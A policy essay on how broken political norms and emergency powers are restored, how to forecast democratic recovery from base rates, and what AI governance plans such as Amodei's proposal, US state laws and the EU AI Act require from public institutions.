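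If both parties always keep the norm, each gets R a year. With each year's payoff weighted by δ relative to the year before, this adds up to R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). A party that breaks the norm gets T once. If its rival then breaks the norm every year in return, the first party gets P a year from then on, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the norm is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is one half. At δ = 0.75, keeping the norm is worth 12 and breaking it 8. At δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and breaking it about 5.7.

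Leaders put less weight on the future if they are impatient or doubt that their rivals will ever be able to retaliate. A party that expects to hold power indefinitely has little reason for restraint. A bigger prize also weakens the incentive for restraint. If the prize, T, rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises to 0.75.

*Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) describes constitutions as "inherently incomplete contracts" because parties can always find legal ways to tilt elections, such as redrawing districts. It argues that parties hold back because they fear the other side will do the same when its turn comes. This deterrent fails if the law gives one party much more room to tilt elections than the other, since the party with less room cannot retaliate in kind.

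### How one breach can end a norm

The formula assumes that each side is sure the other will keep the norm, and a breach destroys that confidence. Suppose the weight on the future is 0.6, which is high enough to sustain the norm, and any breach ends the norm for good. Suppose also that a party gets nothing in a year when it keeps the norm and its rival breaks it. If q is the chance that the rival will keep the norm, keeping it is worth 7.5q + 1.5(1 − q) and breaking it is worth 6.5q + 2.5(1 − q). Keeping the norm is at least as good as breaking it only if q is at least one half.

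If a breach cuts a party's confidence that its rival will follow the norm from 90% to 40%, the party should therefore break the norm too, even though the payoffs have not changed. The rival, expecting this, should do the same. Each side then gets a payoff of 1 a year instead of 3, and neither can restore the norm alone. Real politicians do not always retaliate, and they rarely keep retaliating forever, so the model overstates how permanent a breach is.

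Politicians also disagree about whether a breach has happened. *How Constitutional Norms Break Down* (Chafetz and Pozen, 2018) distinguishes the destruction of a norm, where somebody openly defies it, from its decomposition, where people claim to follow it while stretching its meaning. For example, senators of both parties kept condemning "excessive" use of the filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, while they used it more and more. Chafetz and Pozen consider decomposition much more common and often more dangerous. In the model, gradual decomposition gives the other side no clear moment to retaliate.

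A broken norm can return in three ways. Both sides may go back to restraint, usually because the breach gained little or did too much harm. One side may retaliate until the two reach a settlement. Or legislators may turn the norm into law. Britain took the second and third routes after the House of Lords rejected the government's budget in November 1909, breaking the convention that the unelected Lords left budgets alone. The government called an election and stayed in power, and the Lords passed the budget in April 1910. After a second election and a threat to create hundreds of new peers, they also accepted the Parliament Act of 1911, which removed their power to veto such bills.

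Law works only if the people in power obey it or a court can make them. Helmke and Paine (2022) add in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies* that leaders can use formal rules to weaken a democracy, as Fidesz did with its two-thirds laws in Hungary.

### The two-term limit

George Washington left office in 1797 after two terms, and later presidents treated two terms as the limit, although the Constitution set none. Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in November 1940 and a fourth in 1944. Chafetz and Pozen note that the norm was already becoming unclear, because politicians disagreed about whether it covered partial or non-consecutive terms. Some people in 1940 may also have seen Roosevelt's candidacy as an exception for an economic crisis and a war abroad, which would have weakened the norm without ending it.

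Roosevelt's opponents could do little while he lived. He died in April 1945, Republicans won control of Congress in 1946, and in March 1947 Congress proposed an amendment limiting presidents to two elections. The states finished ratifying it in February 1951, just over ten years after Roosevelt broke the two-term norm. No president has served a third term since, but we cannot tell whether presidents would have returned to the norm without the amendment. The amendment exempted the sitting president, Harry Truman, who gave up his 1952 campaign after losing an early primary. Truman was unpopular by then, so his withdrawal is weak evidence of how strong the old norm still was.

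### Australia's Senate in 1975

Australian politicians broke two norms in 1975, and the norms were restored in different ways. When a senator died or resigned, the state parliament chose the replacement, by convention from the same party. In February New South Wales replaced a Labor senator with an independent, and in September Queensland replaced another with Albert Field, an opponent of the Labor prime minister, Gough Whitlam. The opposition then broke a second convention by using its strength in the Senate to hold up the government's budget. On 11 November the governor-general dismissed Whitlam, and the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, won the election that followed.

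Fraser's government proposed writing the convention on vacancies into the constitution, and voters approved the change in May 1977 with 73% of the vote. The side that had gained from the breach therefore repaired it in little more than two years. The government may have feared retaliation, because Labor had won New South Wales in 1976 and could now have filled seats that Fraser's side vacated there. Even under the new rule, Tasmania's parliament rejected Labor's nominee for a vacant seat in 1987 and left it empty until the next election.

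Australia never wrote the convention against blocking budgets into law, but no Senate has blocked one since 1975. That may be because the crisis that year frightened both sides, or only because no later opposition has had as much to gain.

### The rules made after Watergate

After the Watergate scandal forced Richard Nixon to resign in 1974, Congress turned several expectations about presidents into law. Their later history varies.

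| Rule | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The president must spend money that Congress approves, unless Congress agrees to cancel it | 1974 | In 2025 the administration held back about $4 billion in foreign aid until the money was about to expire, and the Supreme Court let it do so |
| FBI directors serve a single term of up to ten years | 1976 | Presidents fired directors early in 1993 and 2017, and another resigned in January 2025 before Donald Trump could replace him |
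| National emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them | 1976 | Presidents routinely renew them |
| The president must tell Congress the reasons for removing an inspector general | 1978 | Trump ignored a stricter version in January 2025 |
| An independent counsel investigates senior officials | 1978 | The law lapsed in 1992, returned in 1994 and expired in 1999 |

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate departments from within, are the best-documented case. Ronald Reagan fired all those he inherited in January 1981, then reappointed some after protests. George H. W. Bush asked for their resignations in 1989 but backed down. For more than 30 years after that, incoming presidents left them in office. Presidents had returned to restraint twice without a new law.

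The norm against removing inspectors general for political reasons weakened in 2020, when Trump removed five inspectors general and acting inspectors general, apparently over critical reports or unwanted investigations, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring presidents to provide a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", in addition to the 30 days' notice they already had to give, as Law & Crime reported. On 24 January 2025, days into his second term, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in short emails, without the required notice or detailed reasons.

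Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Reyes reasoned that Trump could have dismissed them lawfully with only 30 days' notice, and that losing 30 days of work is not the kind of harm that justifies reinstatement. The law had made removal slower and more public, but courts could do little to enforce it once a president ignored it.

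Inspector general offices have since done less. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) reports that Trump fired 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments, and that by May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, the offices issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. A 43-day government shutdown took up almost a quarter of those six months, so it could explain much of the average fall. But it is a poor explanation for the 54% to 59% fall in investigative reports at the three offices that lost the most staff (Treasury, Education and Housing).

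In August 2026, NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were among the agencies still without a Senate-confirmed inspector general. Current and former staff told NOTUS that some new appointees promote the president. A future president could appoint independent people within months, but those appointees would need some reason to expect that president's successor to keep them.

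Chafetz and Pozen argued in 2018 that Trump's open defiance of norms might be less dangerous than the slow decay of norms elsewhere. The cases partly support this view. Open breaches led to new rules in 1951 and 2022, although the 2022 rule failed the first time it was tested. The filibuster's decline led to no comparable repair.

### Why nobody can give a rate

No dataset of broken norms exists. Whittington (2021), in *Role of Norms*, doubts that we have good tools for identifying norms. Without a list of norms, nobody can calculate what share of the broken ones were restored. Any recovery rate therefore depends on which cases someone chose, and this includes a rate based on the six cases here.

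| Norm | Broken | Response | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The House of Lords does not reject budgets | 1909 | Law, 1911 | Restored |
| US presidents serve at most two terms | 1940 | Constitutional amendment, 1951 | Restored |
| Australian states replace a senator with one from the same party | 1975 | Constitutional amendment, 1977 | Restored |
| Australia's Senate does not block budgets | 1975 | No new rule | No repetition |
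| US presidents do not fire inspectors general for doing their job | 2020 | Stricter law, 2022 | Broken again in 2025 |
| US presidents do not declare emergencies to get round Congress | 2019 | No new rule | Broken repeatedly |

Four of the six norms returned, or 67%. Adding two of Chafetz and Pozen's examples of decomposition, the filibuster and the Justice Department's authority over legal questions within the government, lowers the rate to four of eight, or 50%. Neither rate is a reliable estimate of how often norms return. Writers remember breaches that caused a constitutional crisis, which are probably the most likely to produce a new law, and rarely list norms that faded quietly. A list of famous cases therefore probably overstates how often norms return.

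### How long American emergencies last

Declaring a national emergency gives a US president access to powers in 137 provisions of federal law, according to *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025). In 1976 four emergencies were still in force, one of them declared in 1933. The National Emergencies Act, passed that year, ended the powers based on them in September 1978. In November 1979 Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran. Every president since has renewed it, so the United States has been in a state of emergency ever since (Little, 2025).

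A US president can renew a national emergency with a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Continuation of the National Emergencies With Respect to the Southern Border* (2026), for example, extended two emergencies that Trump had declared a year earlier. Congress could once end an emergency by its own vote, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision invalidated such votes. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. It voted twice in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions.

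The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations from 1979 to January 2026. Five of these only widened an earlier emergency. The other 86 stood as follows on 24 June 2026.

| Outcome | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| Still in force | 48 |
| Revoked by a president | 32 |
| Lapsed without renewal | 5 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 |

Of the 86 emergencies, 38 had ended and 48 were still in force. The median age of those still in force was about ten years. Congress ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023, with President Biden's signature. The 86 emergencies had run for a combined total of about 864 years, so they ended at a rate of 4.4% a year. That is close to the 3.9% rate Lewis found for American agencies, although emergencies are supposed to be temporary. Of the 56 emergencies declared more than ten years earlier, 34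 (61%) lasted at least ten years. The true share is probably a little higher, because presidents ended several short ones only to replace them with a broader declaration on the same subject.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, companies or individuals. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires an emergency declaration for such sanctions, and the declaration tends to last as long as the foreign dispute. The Brennan Center identifies seven declarations that did not rely on that act. Four, for Hurricane Katrina, swine flu, the border in 2019 and Covid-19, ended within about three years. The other three, for Cuba, the attacks of September 2001 and Russian ships, are still in force. Domestic emergencies therefore seem to end sooner, but seven cases is a small sample, and Trump revived the border emergency in 2025.

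Goitein describes how a norm against using emergency powers to get around Congress broke. Before 2019, presidents seldom declared emergencies except to impose sanctions, and those few responded to sudden events. Trump's border declaration was the first meant to get around Congress in a policy dispute. In 2022 Biden tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt, but the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump then declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years. Excluding orders that expanded an earlier emergency, Trump declared six and Biden nine, so Trump's pace was still much faster.

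The sequence fits the model, in which a breach by one side gives the other less reason for restraint. But Biden based his debt plan on the pandemic emergency, which was real and which Trump had declared, so he might have pursued the plan even without the 2019 breach. Courts have restrained presidents more than Congress has. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 act does not authorise tariffs, and Trump ended the tariffs he had imposed under it, but a month later he renewed the trade emergency for another year.

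### Emergency powers in other countries

Emergencies elsewhere have ended at very different speeds. Canada used its Emergencies Act against protesters who blocked Ottawa in February 2022 and revoked the declaration after nine days. Egypt's emergency, declared after the assassination of President Sadat in 1981, lasted until 2012. A new one ran from 2017 to 2021, and parliament approved permanent powers for the army to guard public facilities within days of its end.

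France kept some emergency powers after its state of emergency ended. It declared the emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. When the emergency ended in November 2017, a new law allowed officials to restrict suspects' movements and close places of worship in ordinary times, under somewhat tighter conditions. Parliament made these provisions permanent in 2021. A measure based only on emergency declarations would therefore show a full reversal after two years.

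Governments gave up many of their Covid-era powers. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired after two years, as the act required, and France's public health emergency ended in the summer of 2022. But British ministers had based most lockdown rules on a public health law of 1984, which remains in force. Hungary's government replaced its pandemic emergency in 2022 with one that cited the war in Ukraine, and kept ruling by decree. These few examples suggest that the end date of an emergency is not enough to tell whether its powers were reversed, because they may have moved into ordinary law or another emergency.

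### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments regularly keep part of the expansion they undergo in a crisis. In a war or depression, the public demands action and the government expands. Afterwards it shrinks, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis. Officials and businesses that benefit from the new programmes defend them, courts have approved them, and the public has grown used to them. The government is therefore larger when the next crisis begins.

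Spending offers modest support for Higgs's claim that government does not fully shrink back after a crisis. US federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948, so more than nine tenths of the increase disappeared. Higgs cared more about the reach of government power, where the evidence for his claim is better. In 1917 Congress passed a law for the First World War that gave the president power over foreign transactions. Roosevelt cited that law in 1933 to close the banks. In 1977 Congress limited it to wartime but also passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gave presidents similar powers in peacetime emergencies. Trump used that act to impose tariffs in 2025.

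The main objection to Higgs's account is that nobody can observe how large a government would have become without the crisis. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a very large state, so rising incomes and demand for public services could explain much of the growth that Higgs attributes to emergencies. Higgs also stresses crises after which some emergency measures remained. But Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952 and ended rationing in 1954, and Congress gained more control over emergencies after Watergate, at least formally. Some measures, such as the deposit insurance that Congress created in 1933, lasted because voters wanted them.

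## Turning past rates into a forecast

Researchers have counted recoveries of countries, agencies and staff, though nobody can calculate how often broken norms return. A forecaster can use those counts to estimate how likely a purged statistics office is to be working again in five years. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the inputs.

### Choosing the reference class

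Suppose an elected government has spent several years weakening the courts and regulators, and the question is whether the country will regain its earlier level of democracy. Depending on which past cases are used for comparison, the recovery rate ranges from 16%, for the countries with gradual erosion in Somer and McCoy's work, to 70%, for the declines since the mid-1990s that Nord and colleagues count as finished.

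The choice of reference class can reverse the answer. V-Dem's Policy Brief 42 found that only 11% of declines in democracies stopped before breakdown. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy that covers 1920 to 2019, concludes that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down after it. Both cover roughly a century, so the gap must come largely from how they define backsliding and breakdown.

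The safest practice is to choose the reference class before looking up any rate. Otherwise it is too easy for forecasters to settle on the class that gives the answer they already expected.

### Correcting for small samples

Four recoveries in 25 countries could easily have been three or six. The usual correction starts from a uniform prior, which means treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before looking at the data. The estimate is then (recoveries + 1) / (cases + 2), as if there had been one more recovery and one more failure. For Somer and McCoy's countries this is 5/27, or about 19%. Under the same prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between 7% and 35%.

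| Reference class | Recovered | Raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished declines since 1900 (Nord and colleagues) | 98 of 204 | 48% | 48% | 41–55% |
| Finished declines since the mid-1990s (Nord and colleagues) | 32 of 46 | 70% | 69% | 55–81% |
| Eroding ruler has lost power (Kaufman) | 4 of 12 | 33% | 36% | 14–61% |
| Gradual erosion since 1990 (Somer and McCoy) | 4 of 25 | 16% | 19% | 7–35% |

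The correction changes the rates for small classes by two or three points and hardly changes those for large ones. The classes in the second and fourth rows differ because they contain different kinds of cases. Their intervals do not overlap, so chance in a small sample cannot explain the difference.

The intervals are also too narrow. Fifteen of Somer and McCoy's 25 countries were still eroding or had only just begun to recover. If we count only the ten with a settled outcome, the corrected rate is 5/12, or 42%, which is outside the interval in the table. The formula also assumes that countries are independent, but they go through the same recessions and wars and follow one another's examples. Journal of Democracy's *A New Day for Democracy* (2026) reported a series of democratic gains on 25 October 2026 and suggested that the worldwide decline might be starting to end. If such gains have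 a common cause, counting each one separately overstates the evidence. If the 25 countries are equivalent to only about 12 independent ones, two of which recovered, the interval widens to 5–45%.

### Chaining the steps

A country can recover without regaining a particular function, such as honest price statistics. The chance that the function is back by a given year is the chance of a political reversal by then, times the chance that the law then permits restoration, times the chance that the organisation regains its skill in time.

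If the chance of reversal is 10% each year, which is close to the rate in V-Dem's data from the third year after a decline stops, the chance of no reversal in five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance of a reversal. We also assume that the new government has a 50% chance of getting its changes through, which is little more than a guess because Poland's government mostly failed at this and Hungary's mostly succeeded. With a 60% chance of rebuilding the staff in time, the chance of all three is 0.41 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 12%.

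The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are judgements about what is plausible.

| Input | Range tried | Function back within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of reversal | 3% to 20% | 4% to 20% | 8% to 27% |
| Chance that the law permits restoration | 20% to 90% | 5% to 22% | 8% to 35% |
| Chance that skill returns in time | 30% to 90% | 6% to 18% | 10% to 29% |

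Over five years, the chance of reversal matters most, narrowly ahead of the legal step. Over ten years, the legal step matters most, because by then a reversal is fairly likely at most of the rates tried. With the original assumptions, the ten-year estimate is 20%, and extending the forecast can never raise it above 30% (0.5 × 0.6). A planner who thinks mainly about the next election is therefore focusing on the most important step for a five-year forecast but not for a ten-year one.

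The simple version also gives too high an estimate because it ignores the time restoration takes. A reversal in year five leaves no time to pass laws or train anyone. If restoration takes two years, the reversal has to come within the first three. The chance of that is 27%, which lowers the estimate from 12% to 8%. If restoration takes three years, the estimate is 6%.

Reversals also tend to come at elections instead of being spread evenly over the years. A 10% yearly chance equals about a 34% chance at each election when elections are held every four years. The final estimate is then 10% for a five-year window with one election and 17% for one with two, so checking the electoral calendar is an easy way to improve the forecast.

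### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Multiplying average rates works only if the steps are independent, and they seldom are. A landslide like Tisza's in Hungary produces the reversal and the votes to change the law at the same time. Suppose half the countries in a class have strong courts, parties and civil services, with chances of 70%, 80% and 80% for the three steps. The other half are weak, with chances of 12%, 20% and 40%. The average chances are 41%, 50% and 60%, as in the worked example, and multiplying them again gives 12%. But the strong countries complete all three steps 45% of the time and the weak ones 1%, so the true average is 23%.

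The remedy is to estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In this example, that raises the legal step to 71% and the skill step to 78%, and multiplying the steps then gives the correct probability. Dependence can also lower an estimate, because a late reversal makes the skill step less likely. A Bayesian network applies the same method to longer chains, using a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of the events it depends on. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies such networks to the kind of questions that Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and a RAND programme now put to forecasters for their governments.

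Cases chosen because they recovered, such as the agencies known for coming back, cannot show how often institutions recover. This problem is harder to spot when researchers have a good reason to pick cases by outcome, as in the instability research below.

Rates also shift between eras. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) sorts past democratic breakdowns by cause. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44% of breakdowns. In Freedom House's ratings, which begin in 1972, coups account for only 23%, and incumbents who undermined the system account for 76%. A recovery rate from the whole twentieth century therefore largely describes recovery from coups. A forecaster dealing with an elected incumbent may want a shorter, more relevant period, even though it contains fewer cases.

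The last mistake to avoid is counting a renamed or hollowed-out institution as a survivor. Lewis's data imply a yearly hazard of 3.9%, which gives an American agency an 82% chance of lasting five years. But by that measure, the US education statistics centre would count as a survivor even though it lost nearly all its staff. The forecaster should define the outcome by the work the institution does, for example "publishes the survey on schedule", before collecting cases.

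### How well models of instability have done

The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group, has the longest record in this kind of forecasting. It predicts breakdown instead of recovery, but it uses the same method of finding what past cases had in common. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model for predicting civil wars, state collapses and sudden falls in democracy two years ahead. The model uses four factors: the type of regime, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring states had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. Type of regime mattered most. Partly democratic countries with bitterly divided factions had more than 30 times the odds of instability that full autocracies had.

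Outbreaks of instability are rare, so Goldstone and colleagues built the model by comparing 117 outbreaks with 351 stable cases from the same regions and years. Within that sample, 87% of the cases in the riskiest tenth had an outbreak two years later. That rate can't be used as a forecast, because outbreaks made up a quarter of the sample but only 1.9% of all country-years.

A test on nearly all countries from 1995 to 2004 gives a realistic picture of the model's accuracy. The fifth of country-years that the model ranked riskiest contained 18 of the 21 outbreaks, along with 233 country-years that stayed stable. Countries in that group therefore had about a 7% chance of an outbreak, against 0.3% for the rest. The model classified 81% of country-years correctly. Always predicting stability would have been right 98% of the time but would have missed every outbreak, so the model is useful for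 its ranking of risk rather than its overall accuracy.

That test was not fully blind, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the model's four factors using data up to 2003, although they recalculated its weights for each forecast using only earlier data. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, later found that the model's predictive power peaked during the exact years of the test and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the drop. Two other groups' models, one of nonviolent uprisings and one of armed conflict, had similar trouble. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

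Superforecasters, the best performers in forecasting tournaments, may be about as accurate as the Task Force's models, according to slides by Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy. Those models had roughly an 80% chance of ranking a country that later became unstable above one that did not.

### Breakdown in rich, old democracies

Treisman used statistical models to estimate how likely democracy is to end in a country like the United States, based on income, growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns, the politics of neighbouring countries and other factors. With the latest data available in 2021, the estimated yearly risk for the United States was 0.6% for losing Freedom House's "free" status, 0.07% for ceasing to be a democracy on V-Dem's scale, and 0.04% on Polity's. It was one in five million on a fourth index, which records only whether elections are competitive and open to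 all adults.

Apart from foreign occupations, no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years. On the Polity measure, the hazard of democratic failure in Germany in 1932 was 115 times that in the United States in 2018. For the US hazard to match Chile's 11% in 1972, the US economy would have had to shrink by about 62% in a year.

Treisman also fitted simpler models, with only income and state capacity as variables, to data up to 1999 and tested them on the breakdowns of 2000 to 2018. They predicted 22 breakdowns on Polity's measure, and 22 occurred. They predicted 24 losses of "free" status, against 22 observed, and 30 breakdowns on the elections index, against 31 observed. But on V-Dem's measure they predicted 19, and 40 occurred. Adding more variables raised that prediction to 46, but Treisman already knew the actual number when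 adding them.

An accurate world total doesn't show that the estimate for one unusual country is accurate. The United States is richer and older than any democracy that has failed, so the models have to extrapolate. Suppose such countries have accumulated 1,000 years of democracy without a breakdown. The small-sample correction gives a yearly hazard of 1/1,002, or 0.1%. But one year in Canada is not independent of the next, or of the same year in Britain. If the record is worth only 100 independent years, the hazard is about 1%. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, an undated blog post, applies similar reasoning to 1,076 democracy-years and estimates 0.2% to 1%. That range is a rough judgement, but it is a good reason to be cautious about the smaller figures.

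When a model's estimate is tiny, the chance that the model is wrong usually adds more to the forecast than the estimate does. If the estimated hazard is 0.04%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the real hazard is 2%, the forecast should be about 0.14%, more than three times the model's estimate.

Events since then have tested the estimates only in part. Polity recorded the end of American democracy in 2020, which had a chance of one in 2,500 a year under the model, but Treisman considered the coding inconsistent with Polity's own rules. In 2026 V-Dem stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy, as Resilience's *Hope in a time of democratic decline* (2026) noted, and University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026) described the speed of the American decline as unprecedented. The downgrade doesn't contradict the estimate,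 because Treisman had said in 2023, according to Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, that a loss of quality was quite plausible even though breakdown was very unlikely. But the estimate covers only breakdown, and a country can lose much of what makes its courts and agencies dependable long before it stops being a democracy by these definitions.

There is also a dispute over which factors belong in the model. AFT's *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy* objects that models built on income and age did not fit the American case. Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examine inequality instead. Treisman found no link between inequality and democratic breakdown, but breakdown may have different causes from the erosion that Rau and Stokes studied. In the journal version of his paper, *How Great is the Current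 Danger to Democracy?* (2023), Treisman accepted that the patterns could change.

### Scored forecasts from the United States

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has asked hundreds of experts to forecast specific threats to American democracy. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little scored their forecasts of 69 events whose outcomes were known. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% of them happened. Events that an expert thought more than 90% likely happened 61% of the time. These results fit an earlier argument by Little and Meng that experts rate democracies too pessimistically.

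Little measured accuracy by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Individual experts scored 0.20, and the median forecast of the whole group scored 0.17. Always answering 22%, the base rate, would also have scored 0.17, although nobody could have known that rate exactly beforehand. Correcting the median for the usual pessimism improved the score to 0.10, but Little seems to have fitted the correction to the same 69 events, so the score probably overstates how accurate the corrected forecasts would be for new events.

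Only one of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50% happened, and 13 of the 16 with a median above 75% did. The experts could still tell likely events from unlikely ones, much like the Task Force's model, but their percentages needed adjusting.

Since December 2025 the group has also run a set of questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of the 37 events listed for 2025–2026 had occurred by August 2026, four of them before the questions opened. The 11 included the five events with the highest forecasts and two that forecasters had put at 13% and 7%. Those two had already happened, and AI forecasting systems pointed to the evidence. The forecasters' mistake was more in checking the news against the wording of the questions than in predicting.

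These results cannot yet show how accurate the site is. A question can resolve as "yes" on any day but as "no" only when the period ends on 31 December, so every question resolved so far is a "yes" and the other 26 are still open, or censored. Forecasts also fall as the deadline approaches because less time remains. Bright Line Watch corrects for this by assuming a constant hazard, under which a 30% forecast with six months left equals 51% over a full year.

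The choice of questions also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* points out that Bright Line Watch wrote its questions in 2025 and then checked how many of the same events had happened in 2021–2024. Questions based on the tactics of 2025 will tend to make earlier years look better, so the apparent rise in threats is unreliable.

One correct forecast is weak evidence too. Walsh introduced a set of predictions for 2026 for the news site Vox, including a 60% chance that the United States would lose its V-Dem classification as a liberal democracy. It did, but a good forecaster should be wrong on about four in ten predictions given a 60% chance.

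Forecasts of recovery are scarcer, and the clearest can't be scored for years. In July 2026 experts rated American democracy at 60 out of 100, down from 67 in November 2024. Asked about 2032, they expected 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if the winner is a Republican whom Trump did not endorse, and 49 if Trump endorsed the winner. Combining these into one forecast requires a probability for each election result. If those were 50%, 10% and 40%, the average would be 62, a poor basis for planning because the two most likely outcomes would be 72 and 49.

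## What AI governance plans assume about institutions

Experts surveyed by Bright Line Watch expect the health of American democracy in 2032 to depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. People who draft rules for artificial intelligence don't know who will win, yet most of their plans rely on some public body to test a model, read a safety report or fine a company. Three sets of rules are detailed enough to show what they need from institutions: a proposal for federal law by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; the laws of California, New York and Illinois; and the European Union's AI Act. All three cover frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time.

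### What each plan needs

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) sets them out in detail. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access". A waiting period would stop a much stronger model from immediately helping to build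 its successor, and further rules would limit how fast the whole industry advances.

Congress would have to pass all this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate. Even with a law, an agency would need procedures that hold up in court and staff who can test systems that the developers themselves only partly understand. Someone would have to decide, probably within weeks, whether a new model is enough better than the last for the waiting period to apply. Amodei also wants export controls to keep China from catching up while American companies slow down, so the plan also depends on the officials who enforce them.

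The state laws depend less on government capacity. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In New York, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California allows 15 days. A state needs few staff to prove that a company did not publish a framework, but it needs expertise to judge whether the framework is good. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), so it needs auditors who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies that build them.

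The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body power over AI companies. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to change a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The rest of the AI Act depends on national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

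| Plan | Legal basis | Who has to do the work | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal | A new act of Congress | A federal agency, licensed testers, evaluators inside companies, courts | No law, and a veto is likely |
| State laws | State statutes, which Congress could override | State regulators and lawyers, and auditors in Illinois | California's law is in force; the others start in January |
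| EU AI Act | An EU regulation | The AI Office and authorities in 27 countries | The AI Office has its powers; many other rules start later |

A licensing or testing law also has to specify what happens when the agency does nothing. If the government may block a model, a company can presumably go ahead unless the government objects. An agency that has lost its staff would not object, so a purge would in effect approve every model. If companies instead needed permission in advance, an agency without staff would halt all new models. That guards against neglect, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby against the law and lets a hostile government give permits to its friends.

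### The record since 2023

AI governance bodies are young, and their short history is mostly one of new names and changed tasks.

| Body or rule | Began | What happened next | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Abolished |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and again in autumn 2026 | New mandate |
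| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | Narrower mandate |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 | Stronger |
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | August 2024 | The EU moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | Delayed |

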